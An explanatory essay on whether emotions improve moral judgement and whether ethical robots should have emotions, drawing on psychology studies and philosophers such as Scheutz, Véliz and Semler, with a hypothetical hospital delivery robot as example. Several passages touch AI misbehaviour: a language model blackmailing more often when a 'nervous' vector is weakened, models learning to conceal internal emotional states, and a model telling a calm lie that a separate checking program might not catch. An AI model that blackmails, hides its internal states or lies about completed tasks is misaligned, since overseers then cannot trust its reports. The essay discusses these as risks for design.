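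Some emotions went against the pattern. Remorse led the models to judge actions more acceptable, and relief led them to judge actions less acceptable. The effect of remorse makes some sense in OCC, where remorse implies that the narrator accepts the standard she has broken. That might be a reason to think better of her but not of her action, and the models may have confused the two.

Some of the shifts may also be justified. Some versions began with "Out of" and an emotion, which gives the narrator a motive, and cutting off a relative out of compassion is arguably a different act from doing so out of disgust. A change in the verdict is harder to justify when the version began with "Feeling joy".

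Saim and Jiang varied the narrator's emotions in the text but did not steer the models' internal emotion vectors. Reading about joy may activate a model's "happy" vector, which may then raise its rating, or the model may have learned that people describe good deeds in happy language. Subtracting the "happy" vector while the model reads the joyful version could separate these explanations. If the rating returned to normal, the vector would be part of the cause. Until this is tested, a ward robot that queries a language model about whether Ben did wrong could do so twice, once with the emotional words removed, and call a nurse if the answers differ.

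## Do emotions improve people's moral judgement?

Saim and Jiang's language models changed their verdicts when a story mentioned joy or remorse, while people rating such stories did not show the same systematic shifts. Many psychologists still think people's own emotions shape their moral judgement. If emotions do shape it for the better, that might be a reason to give a machine emotions too.

Suppose a nurse sees a porter shove a patient, gets angry, and judges that he did wrong. Someone who thinks her anger matters could mean any of four things:

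- Emotion accompanies moral judgement. She tends to be angry when she judges that someone did wrong.
- Emotion causes moral judgement. Without the anger, she would have judged him differently.
- Emotion motivates action. The anger makes her report him.
- Emotion makes moral judgement more accurate. When she is angry, she is more likely to be right.

The claim about accuracy does not follow from the others. If the porter was pushing the patient out of the way of a falling cabinet, her anger might cause both her verdict and her report, and both would be mistaken.

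### Emotion alongside judgement

In *Emotion and moral judgment*, Avramova and Inbar treat the claim that seeing someone do wrong can lead to negative emotions as the least controversial in this area. It is harder to tell whether emotion already affects people's judgments while they are forming them. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues used brain scans to look for this effect. They wanted to know why people are more willing to switch the trolley than to push the man off the footbridge. They hypothesized that the thought of pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction and the thought of pulling a lever does not.

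The first of the two experiments had nine participants, according to *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) describe the results in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas that researchers at the time linked to emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, while dilemmas like the switch produced more activity in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, people were markedly slower to call a footbridge-style harm "appropriate" than to answer other kinds of dilemma, which makes sense if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction.

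However, the scans compared one kind of dilemma with another, not people who refused to push with people who agreed, so they can't show that emotion caused the refusals. Greene and colleagues described their findings as correlations. The activity is also weak evidence of emotion. The same areas are active when people are resting, and Quinlan and Cohen cite evidence that the activity reflects how much detail people are holding in mind, not the emotional tone of their thoughts.

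This work grew into the dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that a fast emotional process favours refusing to do harm and a slow reasoning process favours saving the most lives. If so, distracting or hurrying people should hamper their reasoning and lead to more refusals. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, found almost no effect in dilemmas where someone must do harm in person and people disagree about the answer. The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14).

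Quinlan and Cohen also object that researchers infer participants' thought processes from their answers. If half of the participants say they would pull the lever, researchers conclude that half were reasoning about consequences. But about half would also say this if everyone answered at random.

### Taking emotion away

Patients with brain damage provide a better test of whether emotion causes moral judgement. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that normal social emotions depend on. Their intellect was generally intact, but most had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The study compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said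 whether they would take the proposed action.

The patients answered much like the others in 18 scenarios without moral content and in 11 dilemmas like the switch. They also rejected the harm in eight personal dilemmas with an easy answer, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed in 13 hard personal dilemmas, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. In these, their odds of endorsing the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy participants. At that ratio, if half of the healthy participants endorsed an action, about 82% of the patients would.

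Six patients are a small sample, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other studies of patients with frontal damage or frontotemporal dementia who were more willing to endorse such harms. In one of these studies, the patients' skin also showed less arousal when they faced the dilemmas. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite in patients with hippocampal damage, who had more arousal than usual and endorsed fewer harms.

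This is good evidence that something in the damaged region affects moral judgement, but the damage does more than remove emotion. Koenigs and colleagues note that such patients can be irritable when provoked and that they reject unfair offers of money unusually often. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they also tend to ignore intentions and judge attempted or accidental harm mostly by its outcome. A patient might therefore approve of smothering the baby because he feels less emotion about it, or because he attends mainly to how many people survive.

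The study also doesn't show that emotion made the healthy participants' answers more accurate. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, and a strict utilitarian would say the patients got more of them right.

The results also do not show what a robot would need, because all six patients acquired their damage as adults. They show what happens when a brain that developed with social emotions loses much of its capacity for them. A robot that never had emotions could give weight to the baby's death in some other way. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms, which would explain why they answered normally in the easy personal dilemmas. If so, explicit norms can produce many normal moral judgements even when social emotions are impaired.

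### Adding disgust

Researchers can also induce an emotion and see whether people's moral judgements change. Anger is a poor choice for this because, in OCC terms, it already includes a judgement that someone acted badly. Disgust works better because a rotten smell can cause it when nobody has done anything wrong. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments in which participants made moral judgements while or after feeling disgust from an unrelated source, such as a smell or taste.

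| Experiments | Increase in severity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 |
| 31 published | 0.17 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 |
| Published, after correction for missing studies | −0.01 |

An effect of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53% of the time. The correction assumes that small studies with disappointing results are missing and fills in ten of them. Smells and tastes had larger effects than pictures, so disgust may have some influence under certain conditions.

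Even when disgust seems to make moral judgements harsher, the cause might be discomfort in general. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In their first study, the ice-water group judged most harshly.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of .23 across 72,443 people. But Landy and Goodwin point out that strictness could lead to disgust, because strict people may be quicker to notice others' poor hygiene and so feel disgust more often.

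Landy and Goodwin argue that their results count against strong claims about emotion's causal role, although they leave open whether anger at the offence itself affects the verdict. Even if unrelated disgust did reliably affect moral judgement, that would be a reason to keep emotion out of it. A nurse who condemned a porter more harshly because the ward smelled bad would be making a mistake, since the smell has no bearing on whether he did wrong.

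### Knowing and caring

If emotion motivates people to do what they think is right, people with little empathy or guilt might know right from wrong and still not act on it. Psychopathy, which many researchers describe as involving a lack of empathy, seems to offer a test. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* (Mancini and Gangemi, 2021) quotes the conclusion of one study by Cima and colleagues: "Psychopaths know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care." *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) similarly reports a difference in choices but not in judgements.

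Other studies do find differences in judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that people with high and low psychopathy scores gave similar ratings to physically harming someone to achieve a goal. But high scorers were more lenient about making someone afraid, and judged a threat of injury much like a neutral act. This fits other evidence that they have trouble recognising fear in others. They may not see what is bad about frightening someone, in which case they lack knowledge as well as motivation.

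*Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* separately measured sensitivity to norms, sensitivity to consequences and a general preference for inaction. People who scored high on psychopathy gave norms less weight than low scorers did, but gave consequences no more weight. So a person who says he would push the man off the footbridge may mind pushing less than others do, without caring more about the five people on the track. The relationship was weak, however, with a correlation of −.15 between psychopathy and a measure of rule-based judgement among 869 participants.

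These participants judged imagined cases, so their answers can't show whether they would do what they believed was right. To test motivation, researchers need to observe what people do after stating a judgement.

### Two kinds of guilt

Guilt may motivate different actions depending on what it is about. Mancini and Gangemi distinguish deontological guilt, which comes from breaking a norm one has accepted, from altruistic guilt, which comes from harming someone or failing to help. A person can feel either kind without the other. Someone who keeps a wallet he found might think about the owner's trouble, the rule against stealing, or both. In their account, deontological guilt leads people to confess and ask for pardon, while altruistic guilt leads them to help the victim or stay close to her.

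OCC's remorse is closer to deontological guilt than to altruistic guilt, so the ward robot has no grounds for it if its promise to Ana lapsed when the visitor collapsed. A person in its place might still feel altruistic guilt, because Ana went without medicine that the person could have brought. For a robot to make amends in such cases, its designer would have to add a rule based on Ana's loss rather than on a violation.

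Mancini and Gangemi report that the two kinds of guilt also affect judgement differently. In the switch dilemma, people induced to feel deontological guilt tended to leave the switch alone, while those induced to feel altruistic guilt tended to pull it. This complicates the dual-process account, because an emotion can favour saving the most lives. But one of the group's methods for inducing guilt paired angry or contemptuous faces with self-reproach, and sad faces with thoughts about a victim. The faces alone might explain some of the differences.

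The effects of guilt on conduct have also varied. In *Deontological Guilt Differentially Affects Moral Behaviour*, participants could lie to benefit themselves or someone else. Among those without obsessive–compulsive disorder, altruistic guilt reduced selfish lies and increased lies that helped others. In an earlier study by the same group, altruistic guilt had no effect, and deontological guilt increased selfish behaviour. The researchers suggest that the two studies' different ways of inducing guilt may explain the discrepancy. These experiments test motivation more directly than imagined dilemmas do, but a designer can't yet conclude from them which kind of guilt makes people more honest.

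### When there is a right answer

The two kinds of guilt favour opposite choices at the switch, so we can't say which one makes judgement more accurate without first deciding which choice is right. Gambling doesn't have this problem because we can calculate which choices pay best. According to Antonio Damasio's somatic-marker hypothesis, good decisions depend on bodily reactions to earlier outcomes, which mark some options as good and others as bad before any deliberate calculation. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this hypothesis with the Iowa gambling task.

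In a gambling task, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the pay-offs. Ten cards from either of two decks bring in about $1,000 but lead to a net loss of $250 after penalties. Ten cards from either of the other two bring in only about $500 but lead to a net gain of $250. As they played, healthy players began to sweat slightly more before drawing from a losing deck. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not, although they did react to wins and losses afterwards. These patients also played poorly.

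Sweating before a bad choice might help people avoid it, or it might only reflect what they have already worked out. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured sweating in healthy players of the Iowa Gambling Task and asked them about the decks after every ten cards. Players learned to choose well once they had some knowledge of the decks, and their sweating did not differ between good and bad decks.

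Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy participants. In the 15 studies that allowed the comparison, sweating before a choice had a correlation of .22 with performance, accounting for about 5% of the variation in performance. Eight studies compared sweating before good and bad decks, and the effect was smaller, equivalent to a correlation of .10. Simonovic and colleagues warn that publication bias and inconsistent methods cast doubt on both results.

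The task concerns a player's own money, not her obligations to others. And even if people need bodily reactions to play well, a program could do it by keeping a running average for each deck, which would approach −$25 per card for the bad decks and +$25 for the good ones.

Tests of reasoning about rules are more directly relevant to obligation. Mancini and Gangemi quote work by Bucciarelli and colleagues, who hold that emotions and judgements about what one ought to do depend on independent processes that run in parallel. In some situations the emotion comes first, and in others the two occur together. Sometimes the judgement comes first, so the emotion cannot have caused it.

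The card puzzle that Furbach and Schon wrote as a norm is a selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. It has a correct answer, so researchers can count mistakes. *How emotions affect logical reasoning* describes an experiment in which 30 students took a rigged intelligence test meant to alter their mood, then solved selection tasks with positive, negative or neutral content. The hypothesis was that emotion would disrupt reasoning, whereas someone who wants emotional machines would hope that emotion improves it.

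A similar experiment could use the ward. Suppose a rule requires someone to stay with any bed in the corridor, and each card shows a bed's location on one side and whether anyone is with it on the other. To find violations, people should turn over the "corridor" and "unattended" cards. Researchers could first make half the participants angry at Ben. If the angry participants found more violations than the others without suspecting more innocent porters, the anger would have improved their judgement. The experiment would still test only how well people apply the rule, not whether the ward was right to adopt it.

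## Should an ethical machine have emotions?

Even if anger helps people spot broken rules, it does not follow that anyone should build an angry robot. Philosophers have long disagreed about the value of emotion. As *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion* recounts, Seneca thought that reason keeps its power only if it stays apart from emotions such as anger. Aristotle praised people who get angry at the right times, and Hume thought that reason should serve the passions. They were writing about people, who have emotions regardless, but a robot's designer can choose to leave anger out.

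The proposal to give machines emotions can mean three different things:

- The machine recognises people's emotions and reasons about them.
- The machine has functional emotions, which it need not feel.
- The machine feels emotions.

A machine of any of these kinds could also display emotions. In *Should Robots be Equipped with Emotions?*, Brey considers it mostly beneficial for robots to recognise emotions and reason about them, but more controversial for robots to have or express them. Even recognition can be dangerous, because a robot that can tell when Ana is frightened could use that moment to get her consent to something instead of reassuring her. But most of the philosophical arguments are about the second and third proposals.

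### Noticing what matters

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write about machine ethics, hold that a moral agent must be able to identify what is morally relevant in its situation. This suggests an argument for emotions:

1. A moral agent must notice the morally relevant features of its situation.
2. People notice many of these features through emotions, such as alarm at a fall.
3. So an ethical machine needs emotions.

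In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) accepts the first premise but not the conclusion. An agent can learn that someone is in pain by seeing it, by hearing about it, or by inferring it from signs such as brain activity. It needs the information, but it can get it in any of these ways. Noticing is also not enough. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He must notice the likely injury and also count it as a reason against the quick route. An emotion that drew the ward robot's attention to the collapsed visitor would not ensure that it counted her collapse as a reason to stop.

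In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz makes a more practical case for emotions. A robot that tried to calculate the costs and benefits of every possible action would run out of time, and rules cover only the situations its designers foresaw. Affective states, which include moods and emotions, provide a quick measure of how good or bad a situation is, so they could help the robot make a good enough decision. However, Scheutz calls affect "neither necessary nor sufficient" for ethical decisions, because a machine could reach them by reasoning alone, and a machine with emotions could have the wrong emotions.

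This argument supports functional emotions, not felt ones, and it depends on how well they work. Scheutz recommends comparing robots with and without them on both performance and the resources they use. Hospitals would need to be careful about how they combined these two measures. Suppose a robot with emotions detected 90 of 100 collapses, and one without them detected 95 but needed twenty times as much computing. The first would perform better relative to the computing it used, but most hospitals should still prefer the second.

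### Rules without concern

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh worries about robots that follow rules and care about nobody. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Rules alone cannot capture everything that morality requires.
2. A robot that only follows rules is like a psychopath, and therefore dangerous.
3. So a robot with moral tasks should have at least the appearance of emotions.

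Véliz (2021) supports the first premise with an example in *Moral zombies*. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines but would miss others. Semler replies to such arguments that the problem is how people program machines, not that machines lack feelings. A machine can deliberate without following a rulebook. Language models partly support this, since nobody wrote their moral verdicts as rules, although emotional wording can sway those verdicts.

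The comparison with psychopaths is also doubtful. A psychopath lacks concern for others but still wants things for himself, whereas a robot need not want money, status or revenge. Semler suggests that an agent that gets no pleasure from satisfying its own desires might have more desires for other people's good than for its own. She also cites evidence that psychopaths have wider problems with rational self-control, so their lack of empathy may not fully explain how they behave. An emotionless robot would still need to be given good aims to be safe, but so would a robot with OCC emotions, since these include gloating, or pleasure at another's misfortune.

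Coeckelbergh thinks the appearance of emotion may be enough because people, too, judge each other by appearances. He says we need appropriate emotional responses from robots, which would have to learn them. If a response is only a facial expression, it does nothing about the danger. A robot that looked sorry for the visitor and drove on might be worse than one that simply drove on, because onlookers might assume it had called for help. If the response includes what the robot does, Coeckelbergh is asking for something close to functional emotions.

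### Accountability without feeling

Véliz argues that only an agent that can feel can be accountable, which means answerable to others for what it does:

1. An accountable agent can respond to other people's moral claims as reasons.
2. To do this, it must understand harm, which requires some experience of pleasure and pain.
3. Algorithms have no such experience.
4. So algorithms are not accountable.

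Véliz illustrates this with a "moral zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but feels nothing. Someone asks the zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie stops. Véliz doubts that the person's pain is its reason for stopping, since it has never felt pain. She does not think sympathy requires having had the same experience. A person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows something about pain.

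Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without having a mind. According to Véliz, they call an agent accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. If the ward robot brings Ana the wrong medicine, it is accountable in their sense, which gives the hospital a reason to take it out of service. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent implies that we can praise or blame it. Being a source of harm is not enough, since hurricanes cause harm too. This dispute is partly about the word "accountable". Both sides can agree that the robot brought the wrong medicine and that, without a mind, it is not responsible for the mistake.

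Semler's disagreement with Véliz is deeper, because she rejects the second premise. On the account she uses, understanding why something is wrong means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words and apply it to similar cases, none of which requires feeling. An agent can know that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing pain is bad, without knowing what pain is like. Experience can also be a poor guide. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and people can see that hurting an octopus is wrong without being able to imagine its suffering.

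The octopus example is weaker than it looks because everyone who makes this judgement has felt some kind of pain, which is all that Véliz requires. Semler acknowledges this problem, and also that no known agent has moral understanding without consciousness and that people who base responsibility on emotions will not accept her argument. Her challenge to Véliz is more persuasive. If a zombie harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation, anyone who thinks it still lacks understanding should explain what a little experience of pain would add.

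Véliz worries, more practically, that people who blame a machine may fail to hold its makers responsible. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because it does not value freedom. But even if Semler is right that a machine could be responsible, its makers could be responsible too, just as a surgeon and a hospital can both answer for the same mistake. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes looking back to find who was at fault from looking ahead to what someone ought to do. A hospital can look ahead by naming a person who must check the robot's deliveries.

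Véliz's argument therefore does not support giving machines functional emotions. By her standard, a robot with functional remorse that it did not feel would be no more accountable than a robot with no remorse at all. She concludes that people must answer for what algorithms do, and she does not recommend building machines that feel.

### Anger, favouritism and manipulation

Some arguments against emotional machines concern how emotions affect behaviour. Semler cites Arkin's claim that robots might behave more ethically than soldiers in war because they do not feel fear or frustration. This is a reason to leave out those two emotions, not all of them, and Arkin gave a robot a form of guilt. Even fear can be useful, since weakening a language model's "nervous" vector made it blackmail more often. Arkin's claim also compares robots with people, so it does not show whether a robot with some emotions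 would do better than one with none.

Favouritism is a more general problem. Because pity in OCC grows with liking, a robot that let pity decide whom to help would treat some patients unfairly. The program by Ojha and colleagues shows how this could develop. An agent forms a view of each person from its experience of them, and it thinks less of someone who keeps mistreating a person it likes. If Ben were often rude to Ana, and the robot liked Ana, it might come to dislike him. Under OCC's rules it would then pity him less if he collapsed. A designer could remove liking from the formula for pity. The robot could still owe Ana something special because it made her a promise, which holds whether or not it likes her.

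Emotions could also make a robot easier to manipulate. If groaning produces pity, and pity brings quicker service, patients have a reason to groan. Suppose ten patients groan loudly and two of them need urgent help. If ten others who don't need urgent help learn that groaning works and join in, the chance that a groaning patient is an urgent case falls from 20% to 10%. A robot that treated groans as evidence of urgency could learn to give them less weight. A robot whose pity depended directly on volume would keep attending to the loud patients while the quiet ones waited.

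The best reply to the objection that people could manipulate an emotional robot is that a patient can also manipulate a robot without emotions, by falsely reporting chest pain. But an emotional response is particularly easy to exploit if the robot acts on it without checking anything else.

### Scheutz's dilemma

Suppose a robot is helping an elderly woman out of bed, and she winces. It can do its job without reacting, but she may take its blank face to mean that it does not care. Scheutz uses this example to argue that robots without emotions will hurt people. He then argues that robots with emotions will cause harm too:

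| Design | If people and robot understand each other badly | If the interaction goes well |
|---|---|---|
| No response to emotion | People feel ignored | Not available, because people read a lack of response as indifference |
| Displays emotions it does not have | Its reactions confuse or upset people | People form one-sided bonds, which the robot or its makers can exploit |
| Has genuine emotions | Both people and robot may suffer | The robot can suffer as people do |

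Every design does or risks some harm, and Scheutz chooses genuine emotions as the lesser evil, for five reasons. Building robots with emotions would help scientists test theories of emotion. The emotions would help robots act under time pressure and might improve their ethical decisions. Complex machines may also develop emotions that nobody designed, so we should learn how to control them. Finally, a robot with emotions could return a person's affection. Scheutz accepts that this choice would spare people some suffering but might make machines suffer. He compares building such machines to having children, which also creates new beings who can suffer.

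The last reason is the weakest. Even a robot that could love might not love Ana, so her bond with it could still be one-sided. If it did love her, a hospital that replaced it would hurt them both. A company can also make thousands of copies of a robot, and each might be able to suffer. A robot's blank face does much less harm, and a nurse could reduce that harm by explaining what the robot can and cannot do.

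The dilemma also leaves out a robot that has functional emotions but does not feel them. Its worried face would reflect a state that was making it look for another route, so the display would not be empty, and the robot would not suffer. Scheutz would probably answer that a sufficiently human-like machine with these states would become aware of them. Nobody has a reliable test for such awareness, so a cautious designer would give the ward robot only the states it needs and avoid copying the human mind more closely than the job requires.

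Some people object to any display of simulated emotion because it deceives. Beavers and Slattery (2017), in *On the Moral Implications and Restrictions Surrounding Affective Computing*, call simulated emotion a fundamental deception but still argue that it is necessary. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, disputes the view that robot companions offer only an illusion. Nyholm et al. (2023) describe a wider disagreement about whether treating robots as if they were human is ever fitting.

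Coeckelbergh divides the objection into three claims: robots intend to deceive, their emotions are unreal, and they pretend to be something they are not. He replies to the first that current robots have no intentions, and to the second that people happily respond to artificial characters in films and games, and that the artificial origin of an emotion may not matter to someone who enjoys the interaction. The second reply works for people who know the emotion is artificial, but a patient with dementia may not know. Coeckelbergh thinks deceiving such a patient is sometimes permissible if it improves her well-being. He agrees that using robots to reduce human contact is a moral problem, and he advises today's designers to avoid robots that make people feel deceived.

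Hiding an emotion can also mislead people. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that training a language model not to express emotions may leave its internal representations of them intact and teach it to conceal them. If a functional emotion is affecting the ward robot's behavior, the nurses should be able to find out. A message such as "delivery at risk, looking for another route" would tell them without suggesting that the robot feels anxious.

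### The cost of proof

A hospital might want a proof that its robot will never break certain duties. If the robot has no emotions, the proof must show that:

for every situation s that the robot can reach, action(s) is in Allowed(s),

where Allowed(s) is the set of actions that its duties permit in s. If emotions affect its choices, the proof must show that:

for every situation s and every emotional state e that the robot can reach together, action(s, e) is in Allowed(s).

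Suppose there are 1,000 situations, and fear, anger and pity each have eleven levels, from 0 to 10. Then there are 11³ = 1,331 emotional states, and the proof may have to cover 1,331,000 cases. With all twenty-two OCC emotion types, there are about 8 × 10²² emotional states for each situation.

The actual number of cases to check may be much lower, because many combinations can never occur and a proof can often treat similar cases together. If the robot's choices depend only on whether each of three emotions has passed its threshold, there are 2³ = 8 emotional states and at most 8,000 cases. But mood and decay make the robot's choices depend on its past. It might keep a duty on a quiet Monday and break it in the same corridor on Friday, after a morning of alarms. If its standards also change with experience, as they do in Ojha and colleagues' program, Allowed(s) can change too, and a proof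 about Monday's standards may not apply on Friday.

Emotions that nobody designed are harder still to detect. Scheutz compares two robots that follow walls. One has a component for following walls. The other has one component that drives forward and another that turns away from obstacles, and together they happen to keep it beside the wall. An engineer could easily add a light to the first robot that comes on whenever it is following a wall. For the second, she would have to work out which combinations of driving and turning count as following a wall. Similarly, a designer can check a variable called "fear", but if something like fear emerges from the interaction of several parts, there is no such variable.

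An emotionless robot with a memory and a complicated planner can also be hard to verify, so emotions add to an existing problem. Nobody can list a large language model's possible emotional states in advance. Sofroniew and colleagues aim to reduce the risk, not to prove it absent. Besides monitoring emotion vectors, they propose choosing training texts that show healthy ways of handling emotion, such as staying resilient under pressure. They present this as a direction for future work and have not shown that it prevents misconduct.

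### Emotions that cannot cancel duties

A compromise is to let emotions direct the robot's attention and rank its options, but not cancel its core duties. Arkin's governor, which blocks forbidden attacks, and Ferreira's mandate, which limits what an assistant may do, both suggest how this could work:

1. The robot's emotions help it to notice things and to rank possible actions.
2. A separate check, which takes no input from emotions, removes every action that would break a core duty.
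3. The robot does the highest-ranked action that remains.

The robot can choose only from Allowed(s), whatever its emotional state. This makes the proof much simpler, because nobody has to examine each emotional state separately. Allowed(s) must always contain at least one action, such as stopping and calling a nurse.

The compromise works less well for duties to act. Suppose the robot is attending to a screaming patient while another lies unconscious behind it. The check finds no violation because the robot has no belief about the second patient, so its pity for the first in effect keeps it from fulfilling its duty to the second. To prevent this, a designer could make the robot look round the whole ward every ten seconds, whatever emotions it has.

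Ranking can have the same effect. Ana's medicine is due at noon, and the trip takes the robot eight minutes. At 11:40, 11:45 and 11:50, the robot pities a crying patient and ranks comforting him above leaving. Each time, the robot could still reach Ana by noon, so a check that considers only the next moment allows the delay. By 11:53 it is too late. The check should therefore use the latest time at which the robot can leave, which is 11:52. From then on, it should remove every action that would make the delivery late, unless a weightier duty applies.

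Emotions must not change the beliefs that the check relies on. If wishful thinking made a robot underestimate the length of the trip, the robot would leave too late while appearing to follow every rule. Travel times should come from a part of the program that emotions cannot influence.

Two core duties can conflict, as they can with Ana's delivery and the visitor's collapse. The check may then remove every option unless someone has decided in advance which duty matters more. Letting emotion decide would bring back favouritism. Even when two patients have exactly equal claims, a random choice would be fairer than helping the one the robot likes more.

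Sometimes a core duty is mistaken, and a compassionate person would break it. The robot cannot do this under the compromise, but its distress could prompt it to ask the ward manager whether the rule should apply. A person then decides whether to make an exception, although the answer may come too late in an emergency.

A deeper objection is that emotion and reasoning may not be fully separable. Bownds (2017) quotes an essay in which the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that designers should integrate the two throughout a robot's architecture, not just add an emotion module. However, Pessoa is discussing robots that act like humans, and a delivery robot does not have to. In a language model, emotion vectors share the activations that the model uses for everything else, so the check would have to be a separate program that inspects the model's proposed actions. That program could easily block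 an order for morphine, but it would be less able to recognise a calm and plausible lie about whether Ana had received her medicine.
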